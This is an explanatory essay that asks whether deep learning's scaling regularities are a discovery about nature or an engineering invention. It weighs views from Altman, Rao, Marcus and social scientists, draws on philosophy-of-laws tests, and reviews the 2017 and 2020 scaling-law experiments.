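# Is deep learning a discovery about nature or an engineering invention? The evidence, and what it means for forecasting AI

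## The question and the positions taken on it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Its practitioners train a neural network on examples instead of writing rules for a computer to follow. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which they tune until the function gives good answers. They have found that results improve in a regular way as the networks, data and computing power grow.

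People disagree about whether others would have developed something much like deep learning if OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the rest of today's AI companies had never existed. On the discovery view, they would have, because deep learning exposed a regularity that exists whatever its builders do. On the invention view, they would not have, or at least not in this form or by now. Deep learning is then a contingent technology, one that could have turned out differently if people had chosen other designs, or if the hardware, data and institutions around it had been different.

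The answer depends on what counts as "much the same thing". Somebody might have found the same regularity twenty years later, or found it on time and built quite different products on it. The answer also depends on how much history we remove in the thought experiment. One can consistently think that deep learning would have survived the loss of OpenAI but not the much larger loss of the World Wide Web and all the text on it. Some of the people who seem to disagree below are answering different versions of the question.

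### Networks, training, loss and compute

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained it by comparison with the brain in its *Press release* (2024) on the physics Nobel for John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field. In this comparison, nodes that hold values stand in for neurons, and connections of varying strength stand in for synapses. In most modern networks the nodes sit in layers. Numbers that encode the input, such as the words of a sentence, enter at one end. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results, applies one more simple operation and passes on the resulting number. The connection strengths are the network's parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Its output is a probability for every word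 (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next.

The parameters start out random, so the network's predictions are worthless at first. During training, the network receives a passage of real text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training program then computes the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted and is higher when the network gave the actual next word a lower probability. For every parameter, the program works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this on more text an enormous number of times. Nobody enters the rules of grammar or the capital of France by hand. If the finished model can use them, that is because doing so helped it predict text.

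Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce deep learning to four ingredients: an architecture (how the network's operations fit together), a dataset, a task (what the loss measures) and a learning rule (how the parameters change). All of this can be observed, and an experimenter can record every parameter at every step, which is more access than is possible in most sciences. The behaviour is still hard to understand because so many parts interact.

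Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. A bigger network needs more operations per word, and a bigger dataset has more words, so compute and its cost rise with both.

The dispute centres on the finding that loss falls predictably with scale. Researchers train a series of small models, plot each one's loss against the compute used to train it, and find that the points lie close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law. They can then extend the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about the same percentage, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. Although training involves many other settings, Simon and colleagues say that within one family of architectures, the loss on new data follows from just the compute, the amount of data and the size of the network.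 They add that nobody yet knows why.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts. Loss curves do not show how better prediction turns into the ability to repair software or prove a theorem, and a fair amount of the disagreement is about that connection.

### The discovery view

The plainest statements of the discovery view come from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2024, in the All-In podcast episode *In conversation with Sam Altman*, a host asked him whether four or five rich companies would all reach about the same accuracy and then compete for private data. Altman expected "lots of very capable models in the world", explaining that it felt to him as though OpenAI had "stumbled on a new fact of nature or science". He said that intelligence is an emergent property of matter, something like a rule of physics, and so "people are going to figure that out".

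As he made the remark, he told the hosts "I don't believe this literally" and called it a spiritual point. He said this next to the grandest part, about matter and physics, and it would be unfair to hold him to that part. The usable part is his forecast that other people will get there, which he did not hedge.

The forecast may not follow, because a fact of nature is open to anyone in principle but can take expensive equipment to reach. Finding the Higgs boson, for example, required a particle collider that cost billions. Part of Altman's own answer also fits the discovery view less well. He expected "all these different ways to design the systems", with some customers preferring one and some another, as with iPhones and Android phones, which are inventions. He treated the underlying fact as belonging to everybody, but a few minutes earlier in the same interview he had said he hoped OpenAI's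 models would stay pretty far ahead of the rest of the world's.

Altman has often returned to this theme. In a September 2024 essay quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that "humanity discovered an algorithm" that can learn any distribution of data, meaning the pattern behind any set of examples. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, he compared AI with the transistor, which he called "a big scientific discovery that scales well" and which ended up in nearly every kind of product. The comparison is economic. He wrote that people no longer think much about transistors or the companies that make them, and that the gains have spread very widely.

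Altman makes a more exact claim in the same essay, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence would then require multiplying those resources by a constant factor, perhaps ten. He adds that one can apparently spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains". The curves measure only loss, so they don't directly support a claim about intelligence. The claim is also convenient for the head of OpenAI, and a few lines later he writes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. None of that makes the claim false, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

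By October 2025 Altman had a further argument, based on deep learning's record of progress. In the a16z interview *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he recalled thinking of the scaling laws as "one giant secret" and a piece of luck that would not be repeated. Then came reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and he again thought there would not be another such breakthrough. Perhaps, he said, a big scientific discovery always feels like this: if it is really big, "it's pretty fundamental" and it keeps working. The implied argument is that a lucky trick would stop producing advances, so continued progress is evidence of a fundamental discovery. This inference is reasonable but weak, because a technology with many talented people and a lot of money behind it also keeps advancing.

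At least he seems to plan on the assumption that others can follow. He told another podcast in 2026 that he has always assumed good, cheap models will exist, according to 龙's Chinese-language account, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

The writer Venkatesh Rao reached the discovery view by a different argument. His essay *A Camera, Not an Engine*, from the end of 2023, compares the racks of graphics chips that train AI models with the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope does not manufacture the galaxies in its pictures, and he argues that a trained model likewise brings out something that was already in the data. He likens the engineers who report new tricks every week to members of expeditions sending word back from an unknown continent.

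Rao's main evidence is that the arithmetic inside a network is far simpler than the hand-written programs of earlier AI research, yet produces far richer results than anyone would expect from it. He likens this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by repeating one short formula. Nobody designed the intricacy, so it makes more sense to say that mathematicians discovered it. He also holds that how a model processes data stops mattering beyond a point, and that the leading models differ mostly because their training data differ. He concludes that intelligence is a hidden property of data, and that other coherent datasets, such as records of sunspots or ocean currents, would yield intelligences of their own.

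The mismatch is real, and any account of deep learning has to address it. Rao's argument depends just as much on the claim about training data, but that claim has much less support; he credits it to a Twitter thread. His standard for a discovery is also generous, since blockchains meet it. Still, he is clearer than Altman about the practical consequence, which is that a discovery "cannot be undiscovered". He suggests that people like to call frightening new things inventions because an invention seems to leave them the option of not using it.

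### The invention view

Ten years ago the same distinction was used to criticize deep learning as merely invented. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) recounts a talk by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the statistical theory of learning, who told his audience that he was "not so smart as to invent anything". He held that real knowledge comes from understanding mathematics, and that whatever people invent is trivial next to what is intrinsic in nature. The article concluded that deep learning, with its branded models and patented techniques, looked rather artificial by comparison. The scaling curves are a large part of why practitioners have since been able to call deep learning a discovery.

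Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the large AI companies, wrote in Fortune (2025) that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever and "aren't universal laws like gravity". He compared them to Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to carry ever more transistors, which held for decades and then arguably began to slow. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's most important backer, had made the same comparison in late 2024, telling an audience that "these are not physical laws".

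Altman and Marcus disagree about whether the scaling results are a discovery about nature. Altman said in an interview that with these results OpenAI "had discovered a new square in the periodic table". An element is about the clearest example of something that exists before anyone finds it. Marcus quoted the line in *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss* and answered that the scaling laws are generalizations that held for a certain time, while there was enough fresh data and compute. He added that nobody has ever given a principled argument that they would stop models from making things up.

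That reply contains two objections. The first is about what the curves measure. Marcus says that predicting words is not the same as the deep comprehension that real AI would need, so even a perfect law about loss would leave the important thing unexplained. This objection applies directly to Altman's step from loss to intelligence. The second is that the curves are "merely empirical", which is a weaker objection than it seems. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases were also merely empirical when they were announced, and the deeper explanation came later. Calling a regularity empirical describes how people came to know it, but doesn't settle whether it will hold next year or in another laboratory.

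Altman and Marcus interpret reasoning models differently. Altman saw them as another result of a fundamental discovery. Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, took them as proof that enlarging the old models was no longer enough and that the field "needed new techniques". In another essay, he argued that the newer curves, which relate performance to further training after the main run or to the time a model spends on a problem, are also empirical generalizations and will also run out. His forecasts of a slowdown could fail without refuting that logical point. Reasoning models will not settle the disagreement until someone shows how much of the gain came from the new technique and how much from the compute used with it.

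A quite different case for the invention view comes from the social sciences. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, groups large models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that a language model uses an enormous body of human-written text to estimate which sequences of words are probable. The result is an incomplete but useful summary of that text, much as a market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and colleagues consider the algorithms powerful but relatively simple, and write that they "are not really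 the key to the models' success".

Rao takes almost the same position, playing down the processing and crediting the data, but he thinks any coherent body of data would do and that human language happened to be the most readily available. Farrell and colleagues think the data's human origin is essential, because people had to perceive the world, form ideas about it and write them down, and other people had to build the libraries and the Web that hold the writing. Experiments can test this difference, since a regularity that also appears in data with no human author would favour Rao's view.

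The social-technology argument tells us more about what models depend on than about who had to build them. If the essential ingredient is a civilization's digitized text, then any company or university with access to that text might have built them, and the answer to the opening question could well be yes. The argument does rule out a history in which the models exist without the culture. Its proponents also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling will not change this. That separate claim has dated faster, now that companies run such models as agents on long software tasks.

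### The mixed position

The mixed position accepts most of what both sides say. It holds that people discovered the regularity and invented the machines that exploit it. The standard comparison is the steam engine, which is clearly an invention, although the limit on how much work an engine can get out of heat would apply on any planet. The engine came first, and attempts to understand it led physicists towards thermodynamics. Simon and colleagues expect deep learning to develop in the same way. They concede that practitioners found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice, but they argue that a science of the underlying behaviour is on its way.

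The Nobel committee also used both terms, awarding Hopfield and Hinton the prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions". In the explanation that follows, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says Hopfield invented a network and Hinton a method, but it doesn't say which part was the discovery.

*Large Language Models*, a blog post by Epinomy, classifies architectures, training methods and user interfaces as inventions, and the patterns that make the models work as discoveries. It then infers that AI companies cannot keep their advantage by secrecy, because nobody can patent gravity or keep electromagnetism proprietary. This inference is hasty, because power stations have owners and governments license them, even though nobody owns electromagnetism.

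The mixed position is easy to agree with, but it is uninformative unless its holders specify which parts of deep learning were discovered and which were invented. Every bridge is an invention that relies on gravity, and knowing that teaches us little about bridges. Holders of the mixed position need to say whether a very different architecture would have shown the same curve or a different one, and how much of the past decade's progress came from moving along the curve with more compute rather than from researchers shifting it. Someone who gives most of the credit to the curve will forecast much as a holder of the discovery view does, unlike someone who gives it to the researchers.

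Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, reject both labels. They work at Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research arm, and write as engineers. They argue that if AI were a scientific discovery, there should be a general law connecting a model's inputs to its outputs. Scaling laws don't do this, because they relate performance to resources and don't describe how a model will behave when a user asks for help fixing a lamp. Mao and Hong argue that AI also fits poorly as an engineered product, because engineers judge a product by whether it meets its specification, and for most of the questions people ask a chatbot, nobody can write down the expected answer in advance.

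Their standard for a discovery is too strict, since the gas laws count as discoveries and do not predict where any single molecule will go. Their complaint does narrow the possible discovery to a regularity in average performance. A developer may be able to predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will do.

### What to expect if each view is right

Both views can explain rapid spread of the technology and a slowdown in progress, so neither is decisive evidence. Altman expects many capable models because the underlying fact is there for anyone to find. Marcus also expected a crowd at the top with "essentially no moat", but because he thought that enlarging models would stop improving them much and rivals would catch up with the stalled leaders. Telling the views apart requires knowing whether the rivals found their own route or copied methods, hired staff and bought the same chips.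 Rao, who holds the discovery view, thought in 2023 that models might already be close to a ceiling imposed by their data. A slowdown would fit his view if every design hit the same ceiling, but it would fit the invention view if a new design broke through.

The views differ more on control, meaning the power of governments, companies or agreements to decide who builds advanced AI and on what terms. Farrell and colleagues observe that print acquired editors and libel law, and markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators, through long and deliberate effort. Rao's answer to anyone who hopes for something similar with AI is that none of the technology is going away. These views do not strictly contradict each other, since a society can regulate a technology it cannot forget, and the mixed position relies on this.

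| | Discovery view | Invention view | Mixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future progress** | Loss keeps falling along much the same curve as compute and data grow, whoever leads and whatever design they use. Any ceiling is common to all designs. | The trend lasts as long as its particular supports do: fresh data, better chips, new techniques. It can stall, or jump when someone has a new idea. | The shape of the curve persists. How fast anyone moves along it, and how good the starting point is, depends on design and money. |
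| **Diffusion of the ability to build** | Separate groups reach similar results by different routes, even without access to the leader's work. | The ability travels with people, published methods, chips and data. Groups that lack these fall behind and stay there. | News that the method works travels at once. The ability to build the largest models follows more slowly, behind money, chips and know-how. |
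| **Control** | One company's or one country's restraint buys time at most. Limits have to cover everyone who could build. | Choices about design, data and institutions can change what gets built, and withholding key parts can stop a rival. | Nobody can withdraw the knowledge, but governments can still regulate the costly inputs and the finished systems. |

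## What separates a law of nature from a trend in technology

Altman compared the scaling results to a chemical element, and Marcus replied that they are nothing like gravity. A regularity can fall anywhere between a law like gravity and a coincidence, and philosophers who study laws of nature have developed several ways to judge where it falls. These methods apply to loss curves as well as to planets and prices.

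### Laws and accidents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates the difference between a law and an accident with the claims that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are too. Both are almost certainly true everywhere and for all time. The gold claim is an accident, true only because nothing has ever gathered that much gold in one place. The uranium claim is a good candidate for a law because it has to be true, since uranium explodes long before it forms a sphere that size.

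The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next piece will too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the next man is.

Developers treat the scaling curve as lawlike in this sense whenever they train a few small models to predict how a large one will perform. Successful prediction is a sign that something keeps the pattern going, but that something may be human organization rather than a law of nature. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, you ask fifty of the hundred men in a room, and all fifty are third sons. It would be sensible to expect the next man to be a third son too, perhaps because somebody has organized a party for third sons. People also extrapolated Moore's law successfully for decades,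 though it is a trend in technology.

### Laws as the best summary of the facts

David Lewis proposed that the laws of nature are the generalizations in the best summary of all the facts about the world. A bus timetable that reads "every ten minutes from six until midnight" is a summary of this kind, since it replaces a list of more than a hundred departures. Each of Lewis's candidate summaries is a set of axioms with everything that follows from them. Adding axioms makes a summary more informative but less simple, and the best summary is the one that best balances the two. On this view, "every solid sphere of uranium is less than a mile wide" is a law because it follows from quantum theory and the nature of uranium. The same sentence about gold is not a law, because it would need an axiom of its own and would add almost nothing.

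The scaling law is an excellent summary because the formula that Simon and colleagues describe needs only three variables. Lewis meant laws to summarize the whole universe, and software performance is a very small part of that, but Craig Callender, Jonathan Cohen and Markus Schrenk have adapted his theory to other sciences. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, their version does not require the summary to use one privileged vocabulary. The laws of machine learning could then include terms like "loss" and "compute".

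One objection to Lewis is that his criteria can admit facts that aren't laws. For example, the planets all orbit in nearly the same plane. Adding that fact to a summary of the solar system makes the summary much more informative and only slightly more complex, yet hardly anyone would call it a law, since it results from how the solar system started out. The scaling law might likewise partly reflect the industry's common starting point, since most large language models share one architecture, the transformer, and their developers train them by similar methods on much of the same web text.

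Dewar and Weatherall argue in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that if laws only summarize what happens, it is hard to explain why creating a new situation in one laboratory should teach us about the world at large. Scaling forecasts depend on the same kind of inference, since they use small training runs to predict the results of a larger one that nobody has done.

### Laws as relationships that survive interference

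A falling barometer reading reliably precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. If someone set the readings at random, they would no longer predict the weather. Heating a gas in a sealed rigid container, by contrast, raises its pressure, as the gas law predicts. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions of this kind, and he builds his account of laws and explanation on this distinction.

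An intervention must change the outcome only through the variable under study, and it must not coincide with other causes of that outcome. A drug trial fails the second condition if the healthier patients get the drug.

Deep learning has regularities of both kinds. The best available model's loss falls over time, but the underlying causes are spending and research, not the passage of time. The relationship between loss and compute is different, because an experimenter can train the same design with ten times the compute and measure the change in loss. This counts as an intervention on compute only if the rest of the training recipe stays fixed or changes by a stated rule. Comparing last year's commercial model with this year's does not count, since the company has probably changed the data and the training methods as well.

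Woodward's most useful idea for this debate is that invariance comes in degrees. He takes an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring a car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The resulting curve could be very accurate and good enough to drive by, but it would fail on a hill, in a headwind, or after a mechanic cleaned the spark plugs. The laws of thermodynamics hold through all those changes. Woodward still considers the pedal curve a causal relationship, though one with a narrow range, because pressing the pedal does make the car go faster. Hitchcock and Woodward reach a similar conclusion about an equation fitted to predict a plant's height from its water and fertilizer.

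A scaling law is also a curve fitted to inputs and an output, and at first sight it resembles the pedal curve more than thermodynamics. To find out how much more, researchers have to change the architecture, the data and the training method, and see which parts of the curve remain.

Lange rejects the sliding scale in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, arguing that the invariance of laws differs in kind from that of accidents. It may be true that everybody in a room is sitting down, but it would stop being true if someone shouted "Fire!" The laws, taken together, would remain true under any supposition consistent with them. Lange may be right about physics, but nobody needs to claim that much for a loss curve, which a badly chosen training setting can spoil. For regularities that fall short of Lange's standard, the useful question is still which changes they survive.

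### Laws that hold other things being equal

Biologists and economists rarely find rules without exceptions. In a competitive market, a rise in demand raises the price if supply stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) discusses many similar generalizations that hold "other things being equal". Traders cannot opt out of the law of demand, even though people created markets and could abolish them.

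Biology has a close mathematical relative of the scaling law. Kleiber's law relates the rate R at which an animal uses energy to its body mass M:

R = c · M^(3/4)

An animal's energy use is proportional to its mass raised to the power of three quarters, so an animal ten times as heavy as another uses about 5.6 times as much energy. The constant of proportionality differs somewhat between groups of animals, but the exponent stays the same. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, says this relationship went unexplained for many years until theorists derived it in 1997 from the general features of transport networks such as blood vessels. The derivation also assumes that the networks are about as efficient as they can be, which evolution does not guarantee.

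Godfrey-Smith thinks "law or accident?" is the wrong question for patterns like these. For example, under Mendel's first law, a parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene, each with a probability of one half. Evolution could have produced a different genetic system, so in that sense the law is an accident of history. But in organisms that have this system, the pattern follows from how it works. Deep learning could easily be similar, with methods that might have been different but have predictable consequences.

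The usual objection to such laws is that the escape clause makes them untestable. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends or something else is interfering. If "something else" can be anything, no measurement could contradict the law. Scaling laws carry the same risk. When a large run comes out worse than the curve predicted, its developers can blame a bad setting or stale data, and sometimes they will be right. The remedy is to list the conditions before the run. Marcus meant it as a criticism when he remarked that the laws held while there was enough fresh data and compute, but his remark is also a reasonable first draft of that list.

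### Made things and the laws they obey

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, saw "law" and "invention" as compatible descriptions. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he writes that an aircraft obeys gravity even though it exists only because people wanted to fly. A ploughed field is as artificial as an asphalt street, although everything in it grows by natural processes.

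Herbert Simon describes an artifact by its purpose, its inner workings and the surroundings in which it has to perform. A clock's purpose is to tell the time, and its inner workings may be gears and a spring. A sundial serves the same purpose well in Phoenix, less well in Boston and not at all in an Arctic winter. Natural laws govern both the inner workings and the surroundings.

He concludes from this that when a thing is well adapted to its task, its behaviour reflects the task, and we learn little about its inner workings by watching it. That is why very different mechanisms can do the same job, as birds and aeroplanes do, or clocks with weights and clocks with batteries. We learn about the inner workings when the task is too hard. For example, a bridge in ordinary use is just a level surface, and we learn about its steel only when the bridge is overloaded.

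For a neural network, the purpose is low loss, the inner workings are the architecture and parameters, and the surroundings are the data. If networks adapted perfectly, every design would predict equally well and its behaviour would reflect only the data, which is roughly Rao's picture. But real networks fall short, and a loss curve measures how that shortfall shrinks, so by Herbert Simon's reasoning we should expect the curve to reflect the inner workings too. A regular curve could therefore come from the data, from the way networks learn, or from both. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) offers some evidence that the pattern need not come from the data. In its experiments, transformers trained on random walks, which are sequences made by moving at random between linked points, showed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data contained no power law.

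The steam engine, the mixed position's standard example, shows how invention and law fit together. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more economical design in 1769. Nobody yet knew what limited such machines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which an engine works. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work is

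1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, that comes to about 21 per cent, whatever the pistons are made of. The engine owed its existence to flooded mines, cheap coal and ingenious mechanics, and the limit owed nothing to any of them.

The comparison with deep learning is imperfect. Carnot's limit applies to every possible engine, whereas a scaling law describes one family of designs, and a better design can reach a lower loss with the same compute. Deep learning does have one limit like Carnot's. A sentence can often continue in several ways, so no predictor, human or machine, can always guess the next word, and the lowest possible loss is above zero. But this limit doesn't determine how fast a network approaches it, which is what the scaling law describes.

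Inventors are often surprised by their inventions, so deep learning may be surprising without being a discovery about nature. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* observes that only a network's simple structure and its training algorithm are designed, and that people discover what a new model can do. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, speaks of "creation without understanding" and argues that nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from its parts. This is a popular argument for the discovery view, but Herbert Simon also gives a reason to be wary of it. When engineers built the first time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, most of their predictions of performance were badly wrong, and they had to build the systems to find out how they would perform.

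### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

A law about a model's error would be a different discovery from a law about its abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make this distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on data it has not seen falls as a power law of the compute used in training. The strong hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. They conclude that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one.

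The weak version predicts that error will keep falling as compute grows, and would be false if it stopped. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across tasks such as vision, language and audio, which means that a tenfold increase in resources cuts error by about 15 to 55 per cent. They nevertheless find this version "uninteresting", since people care about error mainly because they expect lower error to bring new abilities.

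A theory about compression connects the two. A model cannot memorize everything, so it has to find compact patterns to predict unseen text. Some researchers also hold that the best compact pattern is a working model of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept some evidence for this, including a language model that learned to represent the Othello board and used that representation to choose moves. They do not think this evidence shows that compression produces such models in general.

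Critics of the strong version of the emergence claim start from its definition, which says that an emergent ability appears suddenly and without warning. No result can refute a hypothesis that new abilities will appear if it doesn't specify which ones or at what scale, because its defender can always ask for a larger model. The critics add that nobody has good tests for machine abilities. Human intelligence tests work because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and that pattern need not hold for language models.

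This argument succeeds against the hypothesis as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin state it, but the flaw comes from their including surprise in the definition. A prediction that a model trained with a certain amount of compute will solve a given set of problems can turn out false. Some abilities can also be tested without a theory of machine intelligence. For example, researchers can check whether a model has repaired a program by running it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend something similar when they call for researchers to register their predictions in advance.

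Three researchers at Stanford, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, have objected to the idea that models gain abilities suddenly. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1 per cent to 11, 35 and 90 per cent, so a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees a sudden jump. When the Stanford group gave OpenAI's GPT models partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, the jump disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image tasks by choosing a stricter measure. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that "the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for."

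If they are right, these abilities should no longer come as a surprise, which makes the strong hypothesis testable, but some difficulty remains. Jason Wei, who helped introduce the idea of emergent abilities, defends it in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* and argues that extrapolating from smaller models does not easily predict them. It is also easier to find a smooth measure after a jump than to choose the right one beforehand. And people often need a fully correct answer. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. Forecasters' past results are on record, and the strong hypothesis should not be judged before checking them.

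The weak version deserves more credit than "uninteresting". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves describe how engineers use it to choose a design by testing small models before training a large one. It is also harder to refute than they suggest. Loss has a floor, so the curve must eventually flatten even if the hypothesis is right. Flattening counts against the hypothesis only if it comes earlier than the fitted formula predicts. The weak version is the better candidate for a law of nature, but most people want such a law to deliver the strong version.

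### Four tests

**Does the regularity survive changes of design?** This is Woodward's question, and Kleiber's law suggests that the answer can come in degrees. Perhaps only the general shape survives, or the exponent too, or even the coefficient. If the exponent stays the same in very different architectures, designers have little influence on how steeply loss falls, which would strongly support the discovery view. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) raises that possibility in its subtitle, "If Exponents Are Fixed, Time to Understand Coefficients". If the exponent changes with the design, a new idea could alter the pace of progress, as the invention view holds. Inventors could still make large gains if the exponent were fixed. With an exponent of 0.1, a design that lowers the coefficient by 10 per cent reaches the same loss with about a third of the compute. Evidence that the regularity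 survives also covers only the designs people have tried, which may all be closely related.

**Can it be derived from something deeper?** Biologists learned from the derivation of Kleiber's law what the pattern depends on and where to expect exceptions. A derivation of the scaling law would provide the same information about deep learning. It would support the discovery view if its premises were only general facts about learning from data, since the regularity would then exist for any builder, and the invention view if they included features peculiar to transformers. Failing to find a derivation would prove little, as Boyle's law showed, but it would leave forecasters without a principled reason to trust the curve beyond the range of their experiments.

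One test is whether independent systems and people arrive at the same result, as when different networks come to represent the world in similar ways or researchers separately find the same method. Such convergence suggests that the task, or nature, leads them there, but only if they are really independent. Two laboratories may agree because they read the same papers and trained on the same web pages. If the convergence disappears once such common causes are removed, that supports the view that deep learning is an invention. If only one group ever finds a result, that might mean the idea was unlikely, or only that the equipment was expensive.

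**Does it persist without a coordinated effort to keep it going?** The gas law holds without anyone maintaining it, whereas the party for third sons needs an organizer. If the relation between compute and loss in deep learning is a law, it should pass this test. If all investment stopped tomorrow, a network trained with a given recipe and a given amount of compute would still reach the same loss. The yearly growth in compute would end, because companies have to keep paying for it. If the relation passes and the growth fails, progress could stall for lack of money while the law remained true. It would be worse for the discovery view if researchers had to keep inventing new techniques to hold the curve straight, since the curve would then be a record of their work.

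## Experiments on scaling: what stays the same when the network changes

The easiest of the four tests to run is whether a pattern survives changes to the network's design, because an experimenter can change a network, retrain it and compare the curves. Researchers have made many such comparisons since 2017, mostly because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once and wants to know beforehand how big to make it and how well it will do.

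### How a scaling experiment works

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict the loss of a model with ten billion parameters from models with one million to one billion. It measures each smaller model's loss on text left out of the training data, then plots loss against size on logarithmic axes, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance.

A power law y = c·x^(-a) becomes a straight line on such a plot, because taking logarithms of both sides gives

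log y = log c − a · log x

The exponent a is the steepness of the line, and the coefficient c sets its height. The laboratory fits a line through its points and extends it to ten billion to predict the loss. Repeating this with another architecture gives a second line. If that line is lower but parallel, the new design has a better coefficient and saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If it is steeper, the new design has a better exponent, and the saving grows with model size.

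Loss has a floor, so the line is straight only after the experimenter estimates the floor and subtracts it from the measured loss. Each model in the series also needs suitable settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. If the experimenter tunes the small models well and the large ones badly, the line will bend because of the tuning.

### The experiments of 2017, 2020 and 2022

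Hestness, Narang and colleagues ran the first broad set of these experiments at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and reported them in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). To vary the amount of data, they shuffled a dataset and cut it into portions, each about twice as large as the one before. They then searched for the best model size for each portion and scored all the models on the same held-out examples. The work used about fifty years of computing time on graphics chips.

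In all four fields tested, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 for naming the object in a photograph. Existing theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. The measures of error differ between fields, so the comparison is loose, but the exponents differ greatly. Ten times the data removes about half the errors in image recognition but only 14 per cent of the loss in word prediction.

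Hestness and colleagues then tested different networks for predicting words. They compared LSTMs, the standard language networks of the time, with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure, and the exponents agreed to within about 1 per cent. Using four layers instead of two made the LSTMs slightly worse at every dataset size but did not change the exponent. They also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters. Switching to a newer one, Adam, lowered the loss by about 5 per cent but moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. They reported that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

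Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same kind of work at OpenAI with transformers. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, about two million times as many as their smallest, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Loss fell as a power law with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, as long as neither of the other two quantities was limiting the model's performance.

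These are small numbers, and a worked example shows how small. With ten times as many parameters, the loss is multiplied by

10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

so it falls by about 16 per cent. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.5, and a further tenfold increase would bring it to about 2.1. Halving the loss by size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

The shape of the network mattered little. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their relations to the ideal gas law, which holds whatever the gas is made of. But they wrote that the coefficients in these relations have no fundamental meaning, because their values depend on how the experimenter splits text into tokens.

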